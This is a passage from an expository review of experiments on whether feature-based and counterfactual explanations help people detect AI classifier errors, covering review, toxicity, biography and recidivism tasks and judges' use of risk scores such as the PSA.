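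Book reviews were an exception to the paper's summary that explanations made people accept recommendations regardless of correctness. Highlighting supporting words raised accuracy by 5% on the book reviews that the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone could correctly judge most of these reviews. Participants got feedback, so they soon noticed the model's obvious mistakes. Afterwards, 30% said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews. One participant stopped following its advice after two wrong answers.

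That is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the result. The comparison group saw the same obvious mistakes and got the same feedback, yet it did worse on these reviews than the group with highlights. The highlights may have made a bad prediction look even worse, for example by marking a polite phrase in an otherwise scathing review, but the experiment did not test this.

Highlights could mislead people who are able to read the review, probably in part by leading them to read less of it. A reviewer may praise a book in one sentence and then criticize it harshly. If only the praise is highlighted, a hurried participant can stop there. Among participants who mentioned using the highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster.

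Highlighting words for both sides should make such mistakes less likely. In the pilot, it reduced the harm from wrong recommendations, but also the benefit from right ones. The adaptive version was meant to reduce the harm while keeping the benefit. People did agree less with the model's uncertain recommendations, but 18 of those 25 recommendations were right. Unless people can tell which seven are wrong, being more sceptical of all 25 will lead them to reject more right recommendations than wrong ones.

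Highlighting hand-picked phrases instead of LIME's words did not improve accuracy, although participants liked the phrases. On beer reviews, 53% rated the explanations with hand-picked phrases useful, compared with 38% for the adaptive version with LIME's words. Bansal and colleagues suggest that designers look for explanations that reveal when the model's reasoning is poor, rather than for the most convincing ones.

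The same paper includes a test with logic questions from the US law-school admission exam, on which the model got 65% right and people about 67%. Participants read a sentence or two arguing for the recommended answer instead of seeing highlighted words. These arguments also improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, so the effect isn't limited to highlighted words.

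### Toxic comments

People can judge whether a comment is toxic, but they often disagree, and the answer depends heavily on context. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), Carton, Mei and Resnick gave participants advice from an unreliable toxicity classifier, with and without highlighted words. The highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on agreement with the model, but they reduced the effort the task required.

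*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on an analysis of SHAP explanations that involved no human participants. When a classifier correctly flagged a comment as toxic, SHAP highlighted its insults, and the explanation was easy to follow. When the classifier wrongly flagged a harmless comment, SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was not toxic in context. One misclassified comment was a sarcastic remark about a politician who looks down on "us poor, deplorable masses".

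A moderator who sees one harsh word highlighted might conclude that the model reacted to that word and missed the tone, or she might see the word as the kind of evidence she would expect in a toxic comment. An explanation that is faithful to the model can support either reading, and she still has to judge the whole comment to know which is correct.

### Gendered words in biographies

The experiments so far compared highlights with no highlights. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also varied which words were highlighted while keeping the recommendations the same. Their 600 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher.

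The researchers trained two logistic regression models on separate vocabularies. One used only words related to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used only words that predict gender, including pronouns and words like "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering", which merely correlate with gender. They then chose biographies on which both models made the same prediction. One group saw LIME highlights from the job-related model, a second saw highlights from the gendered model, and a third saw none.

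The models were right on eight of the 14 biographies. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes. The models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. The researchers designed the mistakes this way because earlier work on the same collection of biographies had found that classifiers tend to err in this direction.

Highlights didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones. These differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, only slightly below people who saw no highlights.

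People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the model more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. They also rejected significantly more correct recommendations than people who saw no highlights, and did not reject enough additional wrong ones to make up for it. People who saw job-related words rejected somewhat fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw no highlights, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.097$). The balance between useful and harmful overrides did not improve in either group.

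The reason seems to be that participants treated the highlights as evidence about the model's fairness. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its fairness at 3.53 when job-related words were highlighted and 2.54 when gendered words were. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Both useful and harmful overrides were more common among participants who gave lower ratings.

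If participants reacted only to the kind of word highlighted, this experiment could not have had a different result on average. The gendered model used gendered words for every biography, including the eight it classified correctly. Seeing "she" highlighted therefore gave participants a reason to dislike the model's method but no information about whether the woman in the biography was a teacher.

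#### A smaller gap between women and men

The overrides still changed who was harmed by the mistakes. Without highlights, participants mistook 58.9% of the male teachers for professors, but only 39.9% of the female teachers. They mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male professors. Recruiters who made such errors would overlook women for senior jobs more often than men.

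Gendered highlights cut the second gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points. Participants became more willing to label women as professors and men as teachers, so they misclassified fewer women professors and more men professors. Job-related highlights widened both gaps. They made the model look reasonable, and participants accepted more of its stereotyped mistakes, particularly when it labelled a male teacher as a professor.

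Gendered highlights therefore made decisions fairer by one common definition, equal error rates across groups. Schoeffer and colleagues avoid calling this a success for explanations, because the highlights changed which errors people made but did not help them find more of the model's errors. The improvement also depended on the model's mistakes following stereotypes. If the model had instead wrongly labelled male professors as teachers, overriding it in favour of women could have widened the gap in error rates.

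Hiding the gendered words would not have removed the problem either, since the job-related model made the same 14 predictions. A display that shows only job-related words can make a biased model appear fair. A company could choose such explanations to reassure its users, who would then override the model less.

A limitation is that each participant saw only one kind of highlight. A real classifier would probably use gendered words in some biographies, job-related words in others and both in many. People might then become suspicious of individual recommendations instead of the whole model. This would help them only if the model errs more often when it relies on gendered words.

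### Why the results differ

The three experiments with published accuracies for each condition differ most in how good people and models are at the task.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Beer reviews | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 51.1% | 82% | not tested |
| Model on the test cases | 87% | 84% | 57.1% |
| Recommendation, no highlights | 61.9% | 89% (with confidence score) | 59.5% |
| Recommendation and highlights | 72.5% | 88% | 56.9% (job-related), 58.0% (gendered) |

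If a person and the model make mistakes independently, the model is right in about 86% of their disagreements over hotel reviews, but in only about 54% of those over beer reviews. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow the model will therefore greatly improve their accuracy on hotel reviews and barely change it on beer reviews. Real mistakes are not independent, because some reviews are hard for everyone, so these percentages only indicate the scale of the difference. But they are enough to explain how highlights could have a similar effect on people's behaviour in both experiments but change their accuracy by such different amounts.

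The 10.6-point gain in Lai and Tan's experiment still matters. Getting users to follow a model more often is useful if the model is far better than they are and they ignore it too often. In the same experiment, truthfully telling users the model's accuracy produced a slightly larger gain, and this is easier to do.

People's ability to do the task also limits how many errors they can catch. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a genuine one has little basis for rejecting a wrong recommendation, whatever words are highlighted. Readers of beer reviews do have a basis, but highlights may lead them to accept a wrong recommendation that they would have rejected after reading the whole text.

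Highlighted words are also of little use if they make no sense to the reader. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) asked people about words that a sentiment classifier rightly relied on but that looked wrong to a human reader. Without further help, participants guessed correctly only half the time whether such a word pointed to a positive or a negative review, which is no better than chance. Most of the extra explanations that participants were given helped. The study measured how well people understood the words, not whether they accepted or rejected recommendations.

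Highlighted words that make sense can help people follow a correct recommendation, but they can also make a wrong one more persuasive. "Delicious" is a good reason to think that a beer review is positive, even when the next sentence says that the second bottle was undrinkable. The hand-picked phrases in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were presumably the most meaningful highlights in any of these studies, but they didn't improve accuracy. In the biography experiment, participants understood the gendered words well enough to object to them, but this didn't help them tell which predictions were wrong.

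To catch an error, a reader needs to know why a word usually matters and notice when that reason doesn't apply. Lai and colleagues give the example of a New York hotel review that mentions "Chicago". The word may be part of a specific comparison by a guest who has stayed in both cities, so an informed reader could see that a model is wrong to still count it as a sign of deception. Participants in their study had no chance to catch this kind of error, because the test reviews came from the same 20 Chicago hotels as the training reviews.

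## Recidivism prediction experiments with lay participants

Participants in recidivism experiments have no check comparable to reading the rest of a beer review when they doubt a highlighted word. They see only a few facts about a defendant and must predict whether that person will reoffend. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers showed such profiles to several thousand online workers. Most found no difference in accuracy between people who saw explanations and people who saw only a recommendation or a risk score. Wang and Yin reached a more favourable conclusion about one kind of explanation.

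### Arrests, crimes and missed court dates

The standard task is to predict whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years, but participants often see a different question. Wang and Yin asked participants whether the defendant would "reoffend". Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, used the ProPublica records and asked "How likely is this person to commit another crime before trial?" Those records cover new charges over two years, whereas the question concerns crimes committed before trial.

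Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and the police sometimes arrest innocent people. The mismatch is most harmful when it differs between groups. Suppose that 40 of every 100 defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police catch 32 of them in one and 20 in the other. A model trained on these arrests will wrongly rate people from the first neighbourhood as riskier. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) cites research on crime-prediction systems that learned from racially biased police data in roughly this way.

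The label also affects the overreliance rate, because people who commit another crime without being caught are labeled as not reoffending. Accepting "will reoffend" for such a person therefore counts as accepting a wrong recommendation, while accepting "will not reoffend" counts as correct.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), used a broader outcome. Defendants "violated" pretrial release if they were arrested again before trial or missed their court date. Among the 47,141 released defendants in their data, 15.0% had a new arrest, 20.3% missed court and 29.8% did at least one of these. Many violations therefore may not have involved any further crime. The data also don't show what defendants kept in jail would have done if released.

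### Why neither people nor models do well

In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, people working alone got 63.7% of COMPAS cases right, where guessing would have given 50%. The best of four classifiers got 68%. Liu, Lai and Tan found a similar pattern in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, which used both the COMPAS data and the pretrial data from Green and Chen's study. On defendants like those in the training data, people got about 60% right in both tasks, while a linear model got 65.5% on COMPAS and 68.4% on the pretrial task.

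Green and Chen report an AUC of 0.66 for their model, and Ibrahim and colleagues report 0.68 for theirs. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to violate or reoffend has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models are weak, but both papers describe their AUCs as comparable to those of risk scores that US courts use, including COMPAS.

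The obvious reason is a lack of information. The models used five to seven facts about each defendant, mostly age, type of charge and criminal record. They had no data on whether a defendant would find work, move house or fall out with someone after release. Participants in Liu and colleagues' pilot study thought that a short biography was enough to identify someone's profession, but that much of the crucial information about the defendants was missing.

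A privacy rule in two of the experiments shows how firm the limit on accuracy is. Green and Chen, and later Liu and colleagues, showed participants only defendants whose details matched those of at least two other people in the data. If three defendants have the same age, charge and record, and only one later misses court, any rule that uses only these details must give all three the same prediction and be wrong about at least one. A feature-importance explanation can't prevent this error, because it only shows how much each of those details contributed to the prediction.

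Participants therefore cannot recognise some of the model's mistakes, and accepting them isn't careless. The model is also only slightly better than the people it advises, so even an explanation that made everyone follow it could hardly raise accuracy much. In Alufaisan and colleagues' COMPAS task, people who accepted every recommendation would have gained about 5.5 percentage points over people working alone, compared with 36 points for the fake hotel reviews in Lai and Tan's experiment.

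### Adding reasons to a risk score

Green and Chen ran their experiment on Mechanical Turk in March 2019, with 1,156 participants in the pretrial task. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk of a violation from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. One group saw no score, another saw the model's score, and a third also saw which features had made the score notably higher or lower. Green and Chen hoped that showing the features would stop people from counting the same fact twice. For example, a participant who sees a score of 40% for a young man may raise it to 50% because he is young, even though the model has already taken his age into account.

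Because the answers were probabilities, the researchers scored them by their distance from what happened:

$$\text{score}=1-(\text{prediction}-\text{outcome})^2,$$

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant keeps to the terms of release and 0.51 if he doesn't. Participants received a bonus in proportion to this score, which meant that they earned most, on average, by giving their honest estimate.

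People without the model averaged 0.750, people who saw only its score averaged 0.774, and the model itself averaged 0.803. The group that also saw explanations, in the form of lists of reasons, did better than the group without a score but did not differ significantly from the score-only group. The experiment was large enough to detect quite small effects. Participants who made their own estimate before seeing each score, and could then revise it, averaged 0.782, a statistically significant gain of 0.008 over the score-only group. If the explanations helped at all, they probably helped less than this.

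Participants who saw the model's score did slightly worse on average than someone who ignored every profile and always answered 30%. About 32% of the defendants in the experiment violated their release, so that constant answer would have scored about 0.781. Participants may have struggled mainly to judge how common violations are, and a list of reasons for one defendant's score doesn't help with that.

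In January 2020, Alufaisan and colleagues tested whether explanations would help more in a simpler format, with yes-or-no questions. Half of the 300 participants predicted whether COMPAS defendants would reoffend, and the other half used census data to predict whether a person had a high income. Everyone did ten practice cases and 50 test cases, and learned after each one whether their answer was right. The explanations were "anchors", a method from the inventors of LIME. An anchor is a short if-then rule that is enough to determine the model's prediction for cases close to the one in question, such as this invented example: "more than five prior offences and under 30, therefore will reoffend". Anchors identify the decisive features but don't give them weights, so they are related to feature-importance explanations but don't count as such.

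On COMPAS, neither the recommendation nor the explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. On the census task, where the model was right about 84% of the time, recommendations clearly helped, but adding the rule had no significant further effect ($p=0.28$). Each group had only 50 people, and individual scores in the unaided COMPAS group had a standard deviation of about nine points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of three or four points.

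People who saw a rule did not take meaningfully longer to decide than people who saw only the recommendation, so they may have read the rules very quickly or not at all. When Alufaisan and colleagues asked participants with AI support about their strategy, 80 described using the data without mentioning the AI, 39 said they combined the two, and 16 said they mainly followed the AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing the standard kind of explanation. They trained a small model on COMPAS data, and 559 Mechanical Turk workers each rated 30 defendants from 0 to 10. Two groups saw explanations computed with SHAP. One group saw two full lists, ordered by importance, of the features that raised the score and those that lowered it. The other saw only the top feature from each list. Two more groups saw counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the defendant's record that would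 have changed the model's prediction from high risk to low or the reverse.

Following Green and Chen, the researchers reported what share of the performance gap between unaided people and the model each group closed.

| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Score only | 0.56 |
| Score and all features (SHAP) | 0.54 |
| Score and top features only (SHAP) | 0.47 |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change any feature | 0.45 |
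| Score and counterfactuals limited to age, prior convictions and degree of charge | 0.38 |

No explanation led to significantly better predictions than the score alone, and all four groups did slightly worse. Participants still rated most of the explanations as moderately to very useful, but those who found them more useful did not make better predictions.

### When the score is wrong

Explanations could improve some decisions and worsen others without changing the average, as highlighted words did with beer reviews. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, people followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones, especially on the census task, so they could tell them apart to some extent. Explanations didn't significantly change how often people followed the AI, or how much more often they followed right recommendations than wrong ones, so the experiment gives no sign that the rules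 raised or lowered overreliance.

On COMPAS, ten of the 50 people who saw only recommendations outperformed the AI, compared with three of the 50 who also saw explanations. This is what one would expect if explanations discouraged people from using their own judgement, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

Green and Chen tested whether people gave the score more weight when it was more accurate. In the pretrial task, participants gave it more weight when it was less accurate, both with the score alone and with an explanation. In a parallel experiment on loan defaults, the explanation group was the only one of five to give more weight to more accurate scores ($p=0.006$). This is the paper's most encouraging result for explanations, but it is one success among ten tests across the two tasks, and a standard correction for ten tests would raise the $p$-value to 0.06.

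Participants also may not have been able to do what this test required. About three in ten defendants with a risk score of 30% should miss court, so the score isn't wrong just because one of them does. Under this test, however, the score counts as poor for those three and good for the other seven. Unless something in the profile separates the two groups, a participant can pass only by luck.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked separately at the cases the model got wrong, where it rated someone as high risk who did not reoffend or as low risk who did. On these cases, only one of the four explanation groups did significantly better than the score-only group. That group saw counterfactuals that could change any feature. Neither SHAP display had a significant effect, so there is no clear evidence that lists of influential features helped people resist the model's errors or made people more likely to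 accept those errors.

The group shown counterfactuals did better where the model was wrong but slightly worse overall, so it probably did worse where the model was right. People may have moved further from the score in general. Like other forms of added doubt, this reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

The participants' comments suggest that counterfactuals sometimes helped them notice implausible model behaviour. One complained that the algorithm seemed "off base" because, according to a counterfactual, it would have lowered a defendant's score if he had had *more* juvenile misdemeanours. A list that names juvenile misdemeanours as a risk-lowering factor points to a similar problem, but is easier to overlook. Other participants found the counterfactuals irrelevant because they described how the model could have decided differently, not why it decided as it did. One participant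 started to ignore the counterfactuals because some involved extreme differences in age or very large numbers of convictions.

### Defendants unlike those in the training data

In most experiments, the test cases come from the same pool as the training cases, which favors the model and leaves people little to add. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was why human-AI teams rarely beat the AI alone. They trained their models only on defendants aged at least 25 in the pretrial task and 26 in the COMPAS task, then tested participants on ten defendants in that age range and ten younger ones. For comparison, they ran a third task in which participants sorted biographies into five professions, with short biographies as the unfamiliar cases. Each of the three tasks had 1,296 participants.

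| Accuracy without assistance | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model lost most of its advantage on young defendants. The researchers chose the age limits and the sample of cases to make this drop large, so its size is not typical. People working alone also did about five points worse on young defendants, even though they had not been trained on older ones. Young defendants seem to be harder to predict for people as well as models. This weakens the hope that people have sound knowledge to fall back on when a model is used on cases unlike its training data.

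Human-AI teams still did not significantly outperform the model on unfamiliar cases in any task. Their performance was closer to the model's than on familiar cases, partly because the model did worse on unfamiliar ones. In both recidivism tasks, participants accepted fewer of the wrong recommendations for young defendants than for older ones. But they also agreed with the model less often overall when the defendant was young, so their lower overreliance doesn't necessarily mean they recognised its mistakes. In the biography task, by contrast, people agreed with the model more often on unfamiliar cases.

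#### Letting people question the model

The same experiment compared fixed explanations with interactive ones. The fixed version coloured each of a defendant's seven features by whether it counted for or against a prediction of a violation. In the interactive version, participants could also use sliders and menus to see, for instance, whether the prediction would change if the defendant were ten years older. Some participants had these tools only during training, and others had them throughout.

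Interactive explanations did not make the teams more accurate. In the recidivism tasks, they made participants more likely to find the AI's help useful, but people in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes to finish the experiment instead of seven. When Liu and colleagues asked which features mattered, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and race, and less likely to name the features that carried the most weight in the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that a tool for exploring a model may reinforce people's existing beliefs.

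Their pilot study with 15 students shows how this can happen. One participant saw that the model associated drug offences with violating release, considered such offences minor, and overruled it. Another could not understand why a violent offence pointed towards *keeping* to the terms of release. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may have more to lose, but participants found this hard to work out by themselves. When the explanations showed a pattern that conflicted with their intuition, they trusted their intuition. People are supposed to catch a model's errors this way, but the same reasoning also leads them to reject real patterns.

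Liu and colleagues did not include a recommendation-only condition, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none. They referred readers to earlier studies for that comparison.

### Race and explanations of bias

Participants in these experiments often saw a defendant's race, even where the model did not use it, because judges see it. Green and Chen found that the score's influence on participants depended on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the average estimate of unaided people, participants who saw the score alone gave it about as much weight as their own view for Black defendants, but about an eighth of the weight for white defendants. They also tended to predict higher risk than the model for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. This second pattern remained statistically significant in the group with explanations.

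Four years later, Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite adjustment. Their participants lowered the score more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was larger with explanations, rising from 0.15 points on the ten-point scale with the score alone to 0.59 with the unrestricted counterfactuals. One participant wrote that they had assumed the algorithm was racist and had therefore marked down its scores for African Americans. The researchers attribute the change to greater public awareness of bias in algorithms. In both studies, participants who saw explanations still applied general beliefs about race or about algorithms to individual cases.

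Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of a model's bias in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They recruited 48 laypeople born and living in the United States, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Participants decided whether to grant parole based on profiles that the researchers had built from COMPAS data and paired with photographs of unrelated faces. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes so that every combination of race and sex had the same reoffending rate.

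Every participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart. The chart looked like a SHAP display, but its bars supposedly showed how much each feature contributed to the AI's *ethnic bias* rather than to its prediction. A dotted line marked the total bias and its direction. The experiment used no real model. The researchers made exactly half of the recommendations correct and generated the charts randomly, so the charts contained no information about which recommendations to reject.

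Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Because half of the recommendations were right, acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations can be calculated from these figures. Participants accepted about 49% of the wrong recommendations without the chart and 47% with it, and about 68% and 66% of the right ones, so the chart barely changed their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

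Daish and colleagues base the fairness claim in their title on the absolute gap between each participant's results for Black and white candidates. The gap in accuracy averaged 26.6 points for people alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. But participants made twice as many decisions at each step, and gaps of this kind shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased. Someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race would, by chance, show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but this is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. A valid comparison would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

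The charts were also difficult to use. Participants correctly read the amount of bias from them 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they rated the system significantly less usable with charts than without.

### Wang and Yin's more favourable result

Wang and Yin's experiment from 2021 seems to contradict these findings. They reviewed earlier work and set out three tests that a good explanation should pass:

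- it should improve people's understanding of the model;
- it should help them recognise when the model is uncertain;
- it should help them trust the model when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong.

They applied these tests to two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In the other, 561 participants used data about a patch of forest to predict whether it was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people had said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Each participant judged 32 cases, some where the model was confident and some where it was not, and gave an answer before and after seeing the model's prediction. A final survey included factual questions about the model and questions about how well participants felt they understood it.

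A control group saw no explanation, and the other participants saw one of four kinds. "Feature importance" showed how much the model relies on each feature in general. "Feature contribution" showed how far each feature had pushed this defendant's prediction up or down, as LIME and SHAP displays do. "Nearest neighbours" showed similar cases, and counterfactuals showed what would have changed the prediction.

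On the forest task, many of the explanations passed none of the three tests. On the recidivism task, feature contributions passed more of the tests than the other kinds of explanation did. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people match their trust to the model's correctness, even on the recidivism task. Wang and Yin concluded that the effect of explanations depends heavily on how much people know about the subject.

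The following table compares this result with the others. For Green and Chen, Alufaisan and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, it covers only the recidivism tasks.

| Study | Participants | AI accuracy | Effect of explanations on accuracy | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | 1,156 | AUC 0.66 | None detected | No rate reported; weight given to the score was poorly matched to its accuracy with and without explanations |
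| Alufaisan and colleagues | 150 | 69% | None detected | None detected |
| Wang and Yin | 782 | – | Feature contributions passed more of the three tests than other kinds | Forms part of the trust test |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,296 on each of two data sets | 66–68% on familiar cases, 55–56% on unfamiliar ones | Interactive no better than fixed | No recommendation-only condition |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 559 | AUC 0.68 | None detected | None detected for SHAP; unrestricted counterfactuals helped where the score was wrong |
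| Daish and colleagues | 48 | 50% (simulated) | None detected | About 49% without charts, 47% with them |

Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted as success. Two of Wang and Yin's three tests measure what people know about the model, and people can know more about it without making better decisions. For example, someone who learns that the model relies mainly on prior convictions will do better on a quiz about it, but still won't know whether a particular defendant with four convictions will reoffend.

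The trust test is closer to decisions, but it does not isolate overreliance either. Liu and colleagues explain that "appropriate trust" is the share of all cases in which people accept a right prediction or reject a wrong one, which in a yes-or-no task equals their accuracy. It can therefore rise because people follow a good model more often, even if they accept more of its mistakes. Wang and Yin also counted cases of overtrust and undertrust separately, and the overtrust figure is the relevant one for whether people reject wrong recommendations.

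The displays also differed. A feature contribution is how much a feature counted in a particular case. Green and Chen's participants saw only which features had raised or lowered the score, Ibrahim and colleagues' saw the order but not the amounts, and Alufaisan and colleagues' saw a rule. None of these null results came from the bar charts that LIME and SHAP software usually draws. Showing the amounts might help, although it is not obvious how they would expose a wrong prediction when the features predict the outcome so weakly. All of these displays also described small models with a handful of inputs, and a language model's written analysis of a case is a different kind of support.

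Wang and Yin's knowledge-based explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two tasks, and predicting recidivism differs from predicting forest cover in more ways than familiarity. Their pilot also measured how much people thought they knew. Most people have opinions about why offenders reoffend, but participants in the other experiments were between 60% and 64% accurate on ordinary COMPAS cases. Feeling knowledgeable may make an explanation easier to follow and remember without helping people see where the model has gone wrong.

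Alufaisan and colleagues' census task partly tests this. People have everyday experience of how education, occupation and working hours relate to income, and participants were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones on this task than on COMPAS. Explanations still had no significant effect on whether participants followed the AI. The explanations were rules, so this result doesn't refute Wang and Yin's finding about feature contributions, but it suggests that a familiar subject is not enough to make an explanation useful.

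## Judges and crime analysts using scores and explanations

Participants in the recidivism experiments saw only a few facts about each defendant, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. Judges read the police account of the arrest, hear from lawyers and are accountable for their decisions. Crime analysts can look up a case in several databases. Professionals might therefore catch errors that lay participants could not, or they might pay less attention to the software. The studies with judges give more support to the second possibility. None of those studies displayed feature contributions, so they don't show whether the lay findings about feature-importance explanations apply to judges. A study of British crime analysts did display feature contributions, but it had no comparison group without them and did not measure overreliance.

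### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that courts in several US states use at the first hearing after an arrest. It turns a person's age and criminal record into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second set of rules combines the scores and the flag with other information, such as the charge, and recommends conditions of release.

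Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of such scores in real hearings. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail.

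The printout listed the inputs but not how many points each added, so it did not show feature contributions. The trial compares a judge who has a recommendation with a judge who has none, so it can't show what an explanation would add.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months and concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge chose a signature bond 705 times with the PSA and 705 times without it, about 75% of cases in each group. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) later compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, which staff had calculated for every case. Their counts show that the judge did respond to the recommendations.

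| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Agreement with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge imposed bail more often where the PSA recommended it and less often where it didn't, and the two changes cancelled out overall. The judge's agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, but the judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

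#### Why the court records can't show overreliance

Here a correct decision means a signature bond for someone who would stay out of trouble on it, and cash bail for someone who wouldn't. Suppose the PSA recommends cash bail for a man who would have come back to court without it, and the judge agrees. This is overreliance, but researchers can't detect it in the records because nobody knows what the man would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it prevents researchers from calculating an overreliance rate for the trial.

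They can still calculate whether the PSA changed the number of wrong decisions. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge correctly releases more of them with the PSA, the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on correspondingly fewer:

$$\text{FP}_1-\text{FP}_0=\text{TN}_0-\text{TN}_1.$$

FP is the share of all cases that end in unnecessary bail, TN is the share that end in a correct release, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cases with and without the PSA.

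With new criminal activity as the outcome, correct releases rose from 52.4% of cases to 53.1%, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 points. Releases that led to new criminal activity fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. In total, wrong decisions fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error on these raw counts is roughly seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a method that also accounts for the details of each case, and described their estimates as relatively precise. Even so, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

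They also found no statistically significant evidence that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override. But following the PSA every time would not have been better, because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. The PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25% when deciding without the PSA. In most lay experiments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so agreeing with it more often tended to help them, but this would not help a judge who is better than the tool.

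The published results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout. The judge may have learned what the PSA tends to recommend and applied it even in cases without the printout, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller. The analysis assumes this did not happen. Imai and colleagues report some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but the data included only 400 women.

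### Judges who ignored the instrument

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a points system for sentencing, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. It gives each defendant between 0 and 18 points for the risk of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. For instance, being under 21 adds five points and being over 49 adds none. The judge doesn't see the total. A small box on a form is marked "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. The first label is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, which might help the judge decide whether an alternative sentence would suit the defendant.

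Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 people about the instrument, 15 of them judges. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The state sentencing commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Many judges said that the instrument was not useful. They had settled habits about when to order a report, and in the two most populous counties the reports mostly contained information a judge could get by talking to the defendant. Others didn't know where on the form to look. One judge phoned a supervisor during the interview because they did not believe their county used the instrument at all. About half objected that a formula ignores the defendant's humanity, but Pruss argues that distrust was not the main reason judges ignored the instrument. Even judges who supported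 risk assessment ignored it, and one self-described "cheerleader" preferred the more detailed tool that the local probation department used.

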